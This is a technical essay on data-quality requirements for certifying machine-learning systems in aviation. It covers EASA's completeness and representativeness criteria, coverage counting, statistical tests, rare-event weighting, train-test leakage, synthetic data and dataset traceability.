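Conference slides from EASA (2024) define a complete dataset as one that "sufficiently covers the entire space of the operational design domain" (ODD). The difficulty is deciding what coverage is sufficient.

One method in EASA's concept paper is to divide the ODD into cells and count the data in each:

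1. The developer lists the operating parameters, such as distance from the runway, height of the sun and visibility.
2. The developer divides each parameter into ranges, or bins, as finely as the function requires.
3. Every combination of bins forms a cell. Three parameters with five bins each give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 cells.
4. A script counts the images in each cell. An empty cell, such as "far away, low sun, poor visibility", shows the developer what to collect next.

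EASA doesn't specify how fine the bins should be or how many images each cell needs. Wide bins can hide gaps. For instance, a bin for a sun 0 to 10 degrees above the horizon could be full of images taken at 9 degrees and contain none at 1 degree, where glare may be much worse. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, EASA and Collins Aerospace demonstrated a similar check on only two parameters, the mission pattern and the operating environment, and judged the result by eye.

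Dividing each parameter into bins and checking that every combination of bins, or cell, contains data becomes impractical as parameters are added. Ten parameters with five bins each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 cells. A dataset of 100,000 images can fill at most about 1 per cent of them, even if no two images share a cell. One image per cell would also be weak evidence. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model fails on fewer than 1 per cent of the images in a cell, a tester needs about 300 images from that cell without a failure, or about 2.9 billion images for all the cells.

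### Pairwise coverage

A less demanding criterion is that, for every pair of parameters, each combination of their bins should appear somewhere in the dataset. Ten parameters with five bins each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations, which makes 1,125 in total.

| Number of parameters combined | Combinations to cover | Combinations in one image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 |
| 2 | 1,125 | 45 |
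| 3 | 15,000 | 120 |
| 4 | 131,250 | 210 |
| All 10 | 9,765,625 | 1 |

Each image covers 45 pairs of values, so a few dozen well-chosen images can cover all 1,125 pairs. A dataset of 100,000 evenly spread images would have 4,000 for each pair, which is enough to measure the model's failure rate on each pair.

Pairwise coverage can leave dangerous combinations of three or more conditions untested. A dataset might have images of a low sun over a wet runway, a wet runway with worn markings, and worn markings under a low sun, but none with all three. With ten conditions of five values each, 50 images that cover every pair can cover at most 6,000 of the 15,000 combinations of three values, or 40 per cent.

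Testers of conventional software often accept pairwise coverage, in which every combination of two settings appears in at least one test, because many software faults depend on only one or two settings. This assumption is harder to defend for images. Glare, water and worn paint each reduce the contrast of a runway marking, and the model may fail to detect the marking only when all three occur together. It seems sensible to treat pairwise coverage as a minimum and to add the larger combinations that pilots and engineers consider dangerous.

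### Removing cells that need no data

Developers can also reduce the number of cells by excluding those that don't matter. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage* (2026), by researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), applies this to VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The system has five inputs: the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice. The researchers divided these inputs into bins, which gave 55,296,000 cells.

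They first stopped dividing up two of the inputs, the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice, which left 192,000 cells. Then they removed encounters that could not end in a near-collision, meaning a vertical separation of less than 100 feet. In their scenarios, the other aircraft flies level, and the pilot's own aircraft climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet a minute. With ten seconds left, it can close at most 533 feet, so they removed encounters with more than 633 feet of separation at that point. Finally, they removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 cells.

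The researchers had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier work, but these filled only 2,001 (2.62 per cent) of the remaining cells. The earlier scenarios had not been designed for coverage, and most of the rows fell into the same few cells. Their script also lists the empty cells, which a developer can turn into new simulations. Filling the gaps would be much harder for a camera system that needs real photographs of rare weather.

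The claim that the reduction discards no safety-relevant combination is convincing for the altitude limit, which follows from the aircraft's maximum vertical speed, but less so for the other steps. The first step removed 99.7 per cent of the cells, including situations that can occur in flight. Real aircraft climb and descend, and VerticalCAS uses its previous advice to decide what to advise next. A dataset could fill all 76,416 remaining cells without containing one climbing intruder. Excluding aircraft that are moving apart also assumes that the system gives them no harmful advice, but a wrong instruction to descend might bring them back together. A certifier should therefore ask for a separate justification of each exclusion.

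Some developers may want to exclude combinations because they are rare. The DLR researchers would allow this only if the certification authority accepts it. They also point out that a single data point can fill a cell, so a filled cell shows that someone tested those conditions but not that the model behaved correctly.

According to the DLR paper, Schäfer and Cichon (2025) split the operational design domain (ODD) of an automated vehicle into many small domains and build the argument for completeness from these. Each small domain is easier to examine, but the developer still has to show that together they cover the whole ODD.

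### The Good–Turing estimate

Counting cells gives the same weight to an empty cell that describes a common situation as to one that almost never occurs. The Good–Turing estimate gives the probability that the next input will be of a kind the dataset doesn't contain. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the mathematician Alan Turing with the idea. The formula is

probability of an unseen kind ≈ n₁ / n,

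where *n* is the number of items in the sample and *n*₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 images, each from a different, randomly chosen landing approach, and sorts them into the 9,765,625 cells. If 1,200 cells contain exactly one image, the probability that the next approach falls into an empty cell is about 1,200 / 100,000, or 1.2 per cent. The dataset therefore covers the combinations found in almost 99 per cent of approaches, even though at least 99 per cent of the cells are empty. An airline with 1,000 landings a day would have about 12 a day that fall into empty cells.

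The formula works because removing an image at random imitates the arrival of a new one. The images arrived in random order, so any of them could have been the last. The probability that the removed image was the only example of its kind, leaving none among the remaining images, is 1.2 per cent.

The estimate assumes that the images are independent random samples of the conditions in operation. If the developer used 50 consecutive video frames from each approach, nearly every occupied cell would contain several frames, and the estimate would be close to zero even if the developer had recorded few approaches. The developer should therefore count approaches instead of frames. The developer must also leave out images collected specially to fill rare cells, because they make the sample's frequencies differ from those in operation.

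Someone must also decide when two images are of the same kind. The estimate is 100 per cent if they must match pixel for pixel, because every image is then unique, and zero if the only kinds are "day" and "night". The 1.2 per cent in the example is therefore valid only for those ten parameters and their bins.

The method can't support claims about very rare events either, because with 100,000 images, the smallest estimate above zero is one in 100,000. It also doesn't distinguish a harmless new combination from one in which the model would miss the runway.

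### What the MLEAP project found

EASA commissioned the Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) to find practical ways to meet its objectives, including data completeness. It ran from May 2022 to May 2024. The partners were Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. They chose three aviation applications:

- transcribing air traffic controllers' spoken instructions
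- finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft
- ACAS Xu, which tells drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft

The researchers reviewed more than 80 methods and selected about 20 for testing. They first tried these on simple public datasets, such as handwritten digits and the passenger list of the *Titanic*, and then tried the more promising ones on the aviation data. The table combines results from the MLEAP Consortium's report and the EASA slides.

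| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Compresses many measurements into two axes, so that people can look for empty areas | Showed gaps in ACAS Xu data that was supposed to be complete |
| Search for uncovered patterns | Finds the broadest combinations with too few examples | Useful for data with few categories, but tested mostly on simple datasets |
| Entropy | Measures how varied the images or labels are | A rough first check on the damage photographs |
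| Sample similarity | Compares the items in two datasets | Failed on speech, because none of four ways of turning speech into numbers captured its meaning |
| Cleanlab, a software package | Looks for outliers, duplicates, label errors and poor images | Found blurred and near-duplicate damage photographs |
| Neuron coverage | Records which parts of the network respond to the data | Suggested that the damage model learned nothing from altered copies of its images |
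| Feature-space measures | Examine how the model separates the classes | Worked on digits, but one measure found no usable boundary for dents |
| Completeness ratios | Count missing values | Not needed for the aviation data, which had none |
| Risk-based review | Experts consider what the data may leave out | Suits any data, but depends heavily on the experts |

Searching for uncovered patterns is the method closest to counting cells, but it produces a shorter list. If a dataset has too few night images, the method lists "night" but not "night and rain" or "night and fog". The result depends on how many images the developer considers enough.

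ACAS Xu was a good test of principal component analysis because its data comes from tables meant to cover the whole ODD. EASA's concept paper suggests that an empty area in a plot of the principal components may indicate missing data. The MLEAP researchers' first plot had clear gaps, but they noticed that the tables contain only a few values for most inputs, such as 12 speeds and 41 angles. This probably explains the gaps, though their report calls the results inconclusive. A plot without gaps would not have shown that the data was complete either, because two axes can hide a gap that is visible only along a third.

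According to the EASA slides, the damage photographs included 5,225 images of dents but only 37 of lightning strikes, three of them in the test set. Cleanlab's image checks marked 284 of the 3,659 training images of dents as blurred, but they don't show which kinds of damage are too rare. Even if a model recognised all three lightning strikes in the test set, its true miss rate for such damage could be as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

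The researchers also plotted the damage photographs before and after adding altered copies. The new points were denser but spread over a smaller area, which the slides describe as more complete but less representative. But they also define completeness as coverage of the ODD, so the smaller area could equally mean that the dataset is less complete.

The MLEAP Consortium concluded that all the methods "remain fuzzy in the information they provide" and need rigorous expert analysis. It explains that most of them were not designed to measure completeness or representativeness. Better tools would not remove the whole difficulty, since the consortium also notes that an objective estimate of completeness requires knowing the exact extent of what the data should cover. EASA's concept paper, which draws on the project's results, calls for several methods, chosen case by case, and in most cases extensive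 expert judgement. A certifier can at least ask the experts to record which gaps they found and why they considered each one acceptable.

### Factors that nobody listed

If "dirt on the window" isn't among the parameters, a dataset can have images in every cell, all taken through clean glass. Cell counts, pairwise coverage and the Good–Turing estimate would all miss the gap. EASA acknowledges that nobody can codify every possible image background. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) proposes a method for defining the ODD because EASA requires developers to define one but gives no further guidance on how.

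One systematic way to look for missing factors is to follow the light from the scene to the sensor and ask what could change the image at each stage.

| Stage | Examples for a runway camera |
|---|---|
| Light source | Height and direction of the sun, moonlight, flickering runway lights |
| Scene | Snow, tyre marks, faded paint, building work, a parallel taxiway |
| Air | Fog, rain, smoke, heat shimmer |
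| Window and lens | Dirt, droplets, ice, reflections, flare |
| Sensor | Poor exposure, noise, dead pixels, motion blur |
| Processing | Compression, resizing, delay |

Engineers can look for relevant factors using prompts from hazard studies in the chemical industry, such as "more", "less", "none" and "other than". For runway lights, "none" might suggest a power failure, and "other than" a motorway whose lamps look like runway lights. The developer can then add each factor to the ODD parameters, exclude it from the ODD, or show by experiment that it has little effect. To test the effect of droplets, for example, the developer could add simulated ones to 1,000 images and count how often the model's answer changes.

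A reviewer can check this search because the stages are few and follow from how a camera works. The search is most reliable for the lens and the sensor, which can fail in a limited number of ways. The scene is much more open-ended because the laws of optics do not limit what people might build, park or paint near a runway.

The model may also depend on features that engineers would not think to list. If all the snow images come from one airport, the model may learn to rely on the shape of its terminal building. The DLR researchers warn that a network's internal representation can be nearly the same for inputs that differ in meaning. Developers should therefore keep looking for relevant parameters after training. If many of the model's failures share a feature, such as a type of approach light, they can add it to the parameters and collect more data.

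The search will still miss some factors. The usual answer is to have a monitor detect unfamiliar inputs during operation and switch to another source of guidance. The MLEAP Consortium describes several such monitors. One compares the network's internal activity with its activity on the training data. Another, for cars, predicts the next video frame and raises an alarm if something unpredicted appears in a place that matters for driving, which usually excludes an aircraft crossing the sky.

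Suppose 100 of 10,000 approaches are unfamiliar, and a monitor detects 90 per cent of them but raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of the familiar ones. It detects 90 unfamiliar approaches, misses 10 and raises 198 false alarms. More than two-thirds of its alarms are false, so pilots might start to ignore them.

The developer can measure the 90 per cent only on unfamiliar inputs that someone thought to collect, and the monitor may do worse on others. A monitor that uses the model's internal activity may also miss an unfamiliar input that the model processes like a familiar one. A check against a separate source avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on detecting that the image is unfamiliar. If the model locates a runway 300 m from where the navigation database puts it, the model is probably wrong, whatever caused the mistake.

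## Why are representativeness and independence added to the list?

An aircraft approaching Toulouse reads the database entry for its runway. That entry is right or wrong regardless of how often aircraft use it or what else the database contains. A busy airport and a grass strip each get one entry per runway end, so the database doesn't reflect how often aircraft land at each, and it doesn't need to. Duplicate entries do no harm beyond wasting a little storage.

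If a model misreads 1 per cent of its test images, developers infer that it will misread about 1 per cent of the images it processes in service. This inference holds only if the test images resemble those in service, which is *representativeness*. It also requires *independence*, which means that the model must not have trained on the test images or images closely related to them. The test images must also be independent of one another, because a hundred near-copies of one image can't count as a hundred pieces of evidence.

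An auditor who checks 300 randomly chosen records from a navigation database relies on the same reasoning, but in that case the requirement applies to the audit, not to the database.

### Two definitions of representativeness

The white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) comes from DEEL, a French and Canadian research programme whose members include Airbus, Renault and SNCF. It calls a sample representative if the sample contains key characteristics in similar proportions to the population, meaning every observation possible in the field of application. EASA instead compares the distribution of a dataset's key characteristics with the "actual input state space" of the application.

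The DEEL definition is clearer because it refers to a population, which has proportions, unlike a space of possible inputs. EASA adds to the confusion by asking for data sampled "uniformly (according to the right distribution)". If there are four types of weather and fog occurs on 2 per cent of approaches, sampling uniformly across the types would make a quarter of the dataset foggy, while the right distribution would make it 2 per cent.

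EASA's definition of the operational design domain (ODD) includes the distribution of each operating parameter as well as its range, so a developer can write "fog on 2 per cent of approaches" into the ODD and an auditor can compare the dataset with that figure. Someone still has to find out whether 2 per cent is correct. Delseny and colleagues warn that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown.

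They suggest assessing the sampling plan as well as the sample. If a developer draws 1,000 approaches at random from a year of an airline's flights, the sample should roughly match the airline's operations, even in ways nobody thought to measure, such as dirt on the window. A thousand videos volunteered by pilots might not, because pilots may prefer to film in good weather. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA suggested that aviation authorities ask applicants how they selected their datasets.

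The two documents also differ on which datasets must be representative. EASA wants attention to representativeness in all three datasets. Some of the DEEL group would require it only of the test set, a proposal the white paper calls "very controversial". Opponents of the proposal argue that developers would discover weak training data late, at greater cost, and that the process would lose one level of verification. The second objection matters more for safety. But strictly requiring representative training data would rule out the useful practice of including extra examples of rare hazards. It seems better to let developers depart from the proportions found in operation when they build the training set, provided they record where and why.

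### The chi-square and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests

EASA suggests standard statistical tests for simple parameters such as altitude or time of day. The chi-square test suits categorical parameters. Suppose a developer knows how often each type of weather occurs in service and has a dataset of 1,000 separate approaches.

| Weather | Share in service | Expected approaches | Approaches in dataset | (Difference)² / expected |
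|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 70% | 700 | 740 | 2.3 |
| Rain | 20% | 200 | 190 | 0.5 |
| Fog | 8% | 80 | 60 | 5.0 |
| Snow | 2% | 20 | 10 | 5.0 |

The last column adds up to 12.8. With four categories, a random sample from service would give a total above 7.8 only 5 per cent of the time, so the mismatch is probably not due to chance. Most of it comes from the shortage of fog and snow.

The test result depends heavily on the size of the dataset. A dataset of 100 approaches in the same wrong proportions would score only 1.3 and pass. A dataset of a million with 70.2 per cent clear weather and 19.8 per cent rain would score about 26 and fail, although the difference is trivial. A data quality requirement (DQR) should therefore limit the mismatch, not just require the dataset to pass a test. For example, it could require the share of fog to be within 1 percentage point of its share in service.

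The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test suits continuous quantities such as the height of the sun. For every height, the tester calculates the share of approaches with the sun below that height, in the dataset and in service, and takes the largest difference. With 1,000 approaches in the dataset and a known distribution in service, a difference above about 4.3 percentage points (1.36/√1,000) would occur by chance only 5 per cent of the time. If the sun is below 10 degrees on 30 per cent of approaches in service but only 20 per cent in the dataset, the dataset fails the test.

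This test is weak at the extremes, where dangerous conditions often occur. If the sun is below 1 degree in 1 per cent of approaches in service but in none of the dataset, the omission adds only 1 percentage point to the measured difference, and the dataset can still pass.

Testing parameters one at a time also misses wrong combinations. Suppose half of all approaches take place at night and a fifth in rain, with rain equally common by day and by night. A dataset with the right share of each passes both tests even if it has no examples of rain in daylight. A developer can apply the chi-square test to combinations, but their number soon becomes unmanageable, as it does when counting cells.

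For images, EASA warns that such parameters "might be too shallow". Delseny and colleagues explain that a fair comparison needs meaningful quantities, which pixels don't provide. They consider some image collections easier than others, such as about 90,000 mammograms used in research on early detection of breast cancer. These all show the same part of the body, and hospitals took them using a rigorous, calibrated procedure, so they differ mainly because of factors such as age, genetics and body size. Researchers can sample with some of these factors in mind. Delseny and colleagues consider this approach futile for video of open surroundings unless the developer severely restricts the ODD. They conclude that developers can't guarantee in advance that a set of images is representative, but can detect some cases in which it isn't.

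### The distribution discriminator

EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software, proposed a more general method in 2020. A *distribution discriminator* is a function D that takes a dataset and returns the probability that it comes from the right distribution. It has to meet two conditions:

1. For datasets from the right distribution, D returns a high probability.
2. For datasets from a different distribution, D returns a low probability.

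Both conditions are necessary, because a function that accepted every dataset would meet the first and one that rejected every dataset would meet the second. EASA leaves the design of D open. A developer might use a neural network to turn each image into a few hundred numbers, then compare these with the numbers from a trusted set of recordings. To check the conditions, the developer could give D 200 batches of new recordings from service and 200 unsuitable batches, such as images from another camera or only from summer. If D accepts 190 of the service batches and 10 of the unsuitable ones, its error rate is 5 per cent for each group.

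None of this requires labels. An airline could cheaply record thousands of randomly chosen approaches, and the developer could use D to compare a much smaller labelled dataset with them. The trusted recordings must themselves be representative, but a random sample is much easier to draw when nobody has to label it.

The second condition is the weak point because, as with monitors for unfamiliar inputs, developers can test it only on data they thought to collect. A discriminator that reliably rejects summer-only datasets may still accept one with no images of worn runway markings. It may also reject a good dataset over a difference that doesn't affect the model, such as how the images were compressed.

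EASA advises developers to set the requirements for choosing and verifying a technique before they use it. Otherwise, a developer could try five discriminators and report only the one that accepted the dataset.

### Rare events

A representative dataset contains few rare events. If an obstacle blocks the runway on one approach in 10,000, a representative set of 100,000 images from separate approaches will include about ten obstacles. Even if the model finds all ten, its true miss rate could be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show a miss rate below 1 per cent, the developer needs about 300 obstacles without a miss, and therefore about 3 million representative images.

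Representativeness thus conflicts with coverage, which requires enough examples of every important condition, including rare ones. A dataset with equal numbers of images in every cell of the ODD would be badly unrepresentative. Developers who collect extra examples of rare events have to correct for them later, and the correction differs between training and testing.

Training on the extra examples makes the model overestimate the probability of an obstacle in service. Suppose obstacles appear in 5 per cent of training images and 0.01 per cent of images in service. The odds of an obstacle are then about 1 to 19 in training and 1 to 9,999 in service, so the training odds are about 526 times as high. When the model gives an obstacle a probability of 50 per cent, or odds of 1 to 1, the corrected odds are 1 to 526, a probability of about 0.2 per cent. The developer can correct the probabilities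 this way or choose an alarm threshold to suit service conditions. For a dangerous obstacle, an alarm at 0.2 per cent might still be sensible.

In testing, the developer measures the failure rate separately for each group and weights it by how often that group occurs in service.

| Group | Test images | Failures | Failure rate | Share in service | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
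| Clear runway | 18,000 | 90 | 0.5% | 99.99% | 0.49995% |
| Obstacle | 2,000 | 200 | 10% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| All | 20,000 | 290 | 1.45% | 100% | about 0.501% |

Without weighting, the test would give a failure rate of 1.45 per cent, almost three times too high. But the weighted rate of 0.5 per cent would barely change even if the model missed every obstacle, so the safety assessment must include the 10 per cent miss rate separately. Multiplying this rate by the frequency of obstacles gives one missed obstacle per 100,000 approaches.

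The weights have to come from outside the dataset, for example from airport incident records. If obstacles are ten times as common as the records suggest, the model will miss ten times as many as estimated. Weighting also can't correct for unrepresentative images within a group. If the developer staged all 2,000 obstacle images with the same van, the 10 per cent miss rate applies only to that van.

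### How many independent images a test needs

EASA asks developers for *generalisation bounds*, which limit how far a model's error in service may exceed or fall short of its error during development. One classical bound uses only the training set:

gap < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N].

Here *N* is the number of training examples, *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and *d* is the *VC dimension*, which measures how flexible a type of model is by the largest number of examples it could fit whatever their labels. With *d* = 10,000, which is low for a neural network, and a million training images, the gap could be as large as 23 percentage points. Reducing that limit to 1 point would take about 1.2 billion images. EASA accepts that such bounds are usually too loose to be useful for large models, and directs developers to bounds from a separate test set.

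For a test set, the flexibility of the model doesn't matter. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the failure rate in *n* independent test images differs from the true rate by *ε* or more:

probability ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²).

Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for *n* gives n = ln(40) / (2ε²). For a margin of ±1 percentage point (ε = 0.01), the developer needs about 18,400 images. A margin of ±0.1 points takes a hundred times as many, about 1.84 million. The formula is cautious because it holds for any model and any failure rate, and other methods need fewer images when failures are rare.

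Test images have to be independent, but frames from the same video clip usually aren't. If the model fails on one frame because of glare, it will probably fail on the next. The correlation *ρ* between failures in the same clip is 0 if the frames are effectively independent, and 1 if the model either fails on the whole clip or gets all of it right. To find the equivalent number of independent frames, survey statisticians divide the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of frames per clip. Suppose a test set has 100,000 frames in 1,000 clips of 100, with a correlation of 0.5. The divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the test set gives about as much information as 1,980 independent frames. The margin of error grows from about ±0.4 percentage points to about ±3.

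| Frames labelled per clip | Frames in 1,000 clips | Independent frames they are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1,820 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1,980 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |

At this correlation, a clip of any length provides no more evidence than two independent frames. Labelling ten frames per clip instead of 100 would save 90 per cent of the work and lose only 8 per cent of the evidence. The money saved would be better spent on more clips. A DQR for a test set should therefore state the number of separate approaches or journeys as well as the number of images. Separate approaches may still not be fully independent if they all end at the same airport on the same foggy morning.

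The calculation also assumes that the developer tests one finished model. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) warn in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, that testing several models on the same set can invalidate the guarantees unless developers control it carefully. If a developer tests 20 models and picks the best, that model's score may be partly due to luck. Keeping all 20 results within ±1 point at 95 per cent confidence takes about 33,400 independent images, provided the developer fixed the models beforehand. If the developer looks at the failures, changes the training data and tests again, that calculation no longer holds. EASA notes that such a change may require a new test set.

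### Leakage between training and test sets

*Leakage* occurs when information from the test set reaches the model during development. With video, the usual cause is splitting individual frames at random. If a developer randomly assigns 80 per cent of all frames to the training set, almost every test frame has a neighbour there, recorded a fraction of a second earlier or later. A model can then do well in the test by recognising the scene.

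Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) measured the effect on medical scans in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification using 2D convolutional neural networks*. They trained networks to recognise Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from single slices of brain scans. They compared a random split of the slices, which put slices of the same brain in both the training and test sets, with a split that kept each person's slices in one set. On four collections of scans, the random split raised the measured accuracy by 29 to 55 per cent.

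They then gave the people in one collection random labels, so there was nothing about the disease to learn. Accuracy was 50 per cent, the same as guessing, when the data were split by person, but about 96 per cent when they were split by slice. The networks could only have reached the higher figure by identifying individual brains and reproducing their labels.

To prevent this, developers assign each group entirely to one set before doing anything else with the data. In medicine, the group is usually the patient. The right group depends on what the developer wants to claim. If a signal reader will be used only on the lines in its training data, a test on new journeys along those lines is fair. If the railway wants to use it on other lines, the test set needs routes that are absent from the training set. Likewise, a runway detector for use at any airport needs a test set with airports that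 are absent from the training set. In Cityscapes, the collection of street scenes, all images from a given city are in the same set.

Splitting by group makes the test results less biased but also less precise. If a developer has recordings from 20 airports and reserves four for testing, the test estimates performance at other airports from a sample of four, even with 50,000 images from each. Those four may also be unrepresentative, for instance if none has a runway by the sea.

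EASA's definition of independence covers this problem because it requires that two datasets share no data and also have "a certain level of statistical independence". But EASA's compliance guidance explains the requirement only as having no data points in common, which neighbouring video frames satisfy because their pixels differ slightly.

The order of EASA's steps could also mislead developers. EASA lists splitting the data into three sets as the last step of data management, after filling in missing values and adding altered copies of images. A developer who followed this order could put a photograph in the training set and its mirror image in the test set. Filling in missing values with an average from the whole dataset would carry information from the test images into training. Splitting the data first avoids both problems.

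### Synthetic data

A simulator can produce as many images of obstacles, snowstorms and low sun as a developer wants. It can also label them exactly, because the program that draws a runway has the coordinates of its corners. The label error rate can therefore be practically zero even when the images differ from real ones in texture, lighting, clutter or the way objects appear together.

Hoyer, Dai and Van Gool (2022) measured this gap for street scenes in *DAFormer*. The networks had to assign every pixel to a class such as road, car or pedestrian. They were scored by the overlap between predicted and labelled areas, averaged over 19 classes, where 100 is perfect. A network trained on about 25,000 images from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* scored 45.6 on real images from Cityscapes. The same type of network scored 76.4 after training on about 3,000 real images, roughly an eighth as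 many.

The researchers then trained an improved network on the game images and unlabelled real images, and it scored 68.3. A year later, Hoyer, Dai and colleagues (2023) raised the score to 75.9 in *MIC*, again without real labels. This suggests that the game images mostly lacked the right distribution, which unlabelled real images can supply. Each score is an average over 19 classes, so it can still hide a poor result for a rare but important class.

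A developer can check whether synthetic training images help by testing the model on real ones, but there is no such check when the test set itself is synthetic. Testing on 18,400 independent synthetic images gives the failure rate in the simulator to within 1 percentage point, but another million images would not show how far that rate differs from the failure rate in service.

The developer can estimate the difference by recreating real approaches in the simulator and comparing the model's results on the real and synthetic images. Suppose the model misses the runway in 2 per cent of real fog images but only 0.5 per cent of their synthetic copies. The simulated fog is too easy, so the developer should not rely on the simulator's results for freezing fog, for which there may be no real images. A close match in ordinary fog would make those results more credible, though the simulator might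 still simulate ice on the lens inaccurately.

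## How far do traceability, resolution and format carry over?

A developer who discovers that a simulator draws fog too thinly has to find all the images it produced and every model trained on them. This requires traceability, the ability to follow an item back to its origin through every change. EASA's *Concept Paper*, in its means of compliance DM-07-4, requires the developer to establish "unambiguous traceability" from the datasets to the source data, including intermediate versions, and to show that each operation on the data is reproducible.

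Most traceability requirements are familiar from certified databases, and software developers already have the tools to meet them. A unique identifier distinguishes an image from near-copies, a checksum shows whether a file has changed, and version control preserves earlier states of the dataset. The FAA expects companies to document their data processes from origination to loading, and to maintain them throughout the life of the installed equipment. If the same rule applied to a model used in flight for 25 years, the developer would need to keep the images and the processing programs usable for that long.

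An operation is reproducible if a second engineer who runs it on the same input gets the same output. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) presents a method for deriving an operational design domain (ODD) from recorded data. The method puts the records in a fixed order and has a rule for ties, so shuffling the input doesn't change the result, apart from rounding. But it relies on "the surrounding data-management process" for traceability to the source data. Reproducible processing of images from an unknown source would meet only half of DM-07-4.

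### One image from camera to training batch

Suppose a camera on an aircraft photographs a runway during an approach. The developer could keep these records as the image moves towards training:

| Step | Record |
|---|---|
| Capture | Image identifier, checksum, camera and lens, exposure, time, aircraft position |
| Transfer | Sender, recipient, date, result of a second checksum |
| Cleaning and cropping | Program version, settings, identifiers of the old and new files |
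| Labelling | Annotator, version of the annotation rules, labelling tool, date |
| Review | Each original label, the final label, who settled any disagreement and why |
| Allocation | The approach it belongs to, its set (training, validation or test), dataset version |
| Resizing and random alterations | Program version, settings, random seed |
| Training batch | Training run, random seed for the order of the images |

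The labelling and review steps have no close equivalent for a runway threshold. The version of the annotation rules matters because developers often revise them. Suppose version 3 lowers the minimum height for labelling a vehicle on the runway from 40 pixels to 25, after annotators have finished 60,000 of 100,000 images. If each label records the version number, the developer can find those 60,000 images and have them rechecked. Without it, nobody can tell whether an annotator left a 30-pixel vehicle unlabelled by mistake or because of the old rule.

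The annotator's identity is useful for similar reasons. If one annotator has confused taxiways with runways, the developer can recheck that person's 2,000 labels instead of all 100,000. An outside annotation company may hold these records. The FAA has a sensible rule for the equivalent case in navigation data. A company that holds a Type 2 letter and uses another organisation to process its data must keep that organisation's records accessible and under its own control.

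Storing every result of the last two steps would take a lot of space. Training might pass over the 100,000 images 50 times and alter each one differently every time, producing 5 million altered images. The developer only needs to store the *random seed*, the number from which the program generates its random choices, because the same seed and program will produce the same alterations. Repeating the whole training run may still give a slightly different model, since parallel processors can add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. The developer should therefore keep the trained model as well as the instructions for making it.

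### Machine-readable documentation

MLCommons, an industry and research consortium, publishes Croissant, a format for describing machine-learning datasets in a file that software can read. The paper that introduced the format, *Croissant*, reported that repositories holding hundreds of thousands of datasets supported it. MLCommons (2026) announced version 1.1, which adds a way to record lineage.

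MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) defines a dataset description that lists the files, the fields in each record and, where relevant, the division into training, validation and test sets. For lineage, it uses PROV-O, a general web standard with terms for an item's source, the activity that produced it and the person or program responsible. A developer can attach this information to the whole dataset, one file or a single value. One of the specification's examples names the annotator of each label, and a developer could add the version of the annotation rules in the same way.

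However, most of this is optional. Croissant's required fields include a name, licence, creator and publication date. MLCommons recommends a version number, checksums and lineage but does not require them. A dataset can therefore conform to Croissant without meeting DM-07-4.

MLCommons' versioning advice for "live" datasets, which grow continuously, is also unsuitable for certification. MLCommons recommends leaving the version number unchanged when newer data arrives but the structure stays the same, so two developers could train on different images and both correctly report using version 2.0. A certification project needs a frozen copy with a checksum for every file.

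### Where the chain breaks

If a navigation system guides aircraft 40 m to the left of a runway, an investigator can trace the error to one coordinate and have it corrected in the next edition. If a model fails to find a runway at dusk, complete lineage records give the investigator the history of all 100,000 training images but don't show which, if any, caused the failure.

Aviation engineers also use "traceability" for the link between software and its requirements. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, they can follow a requirement through the design to the lines of code that implement it. SAE International and EUROCAE acknowledge that a low-level design developed by a machine "is not directly traceable to functional needs". *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* argues that the training process and the model's internal numbers take the place of source code, and that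 the requirements specify neither. But EASA expects developers to write requirements for the learning algorithm, the training environment and the starting values, so the argument holds fully only for the internal numbers, which nobody specifies in advance.

Correcting a faulty training image has no effect on the aircraft until the developer retrains the model and tests the new version. (A corrected test label is different, because the developer can recalculate the score at once.)

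### What influence estimation computes

The direct way to test whether an image caused a failure is to retrain the model without it and see whether the failure disappears. At ten hours per training run, doing this for each of 100,000 images would take about 114 years on one machine. *Influence functions*, a method from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that they calculate how a tiny increase in the weight of one training item would change the model and its predictions.

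For a training item *z* and a test item *q*, the influence is

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

*L* is the model's error on an item, and the *gradient* ∇L lists how that error would change with each of the model's internal numbers. *H*, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training error curves around the finished model, and so how far the internal numbers would move if the item were removed. Dividing the influence by the number of training items gives the estimated change in the error on *q* after removing *z*. This value is positive when *z* helps with *q* and negative when *z* makes the error worse, so an investigator would look for the most negative values.

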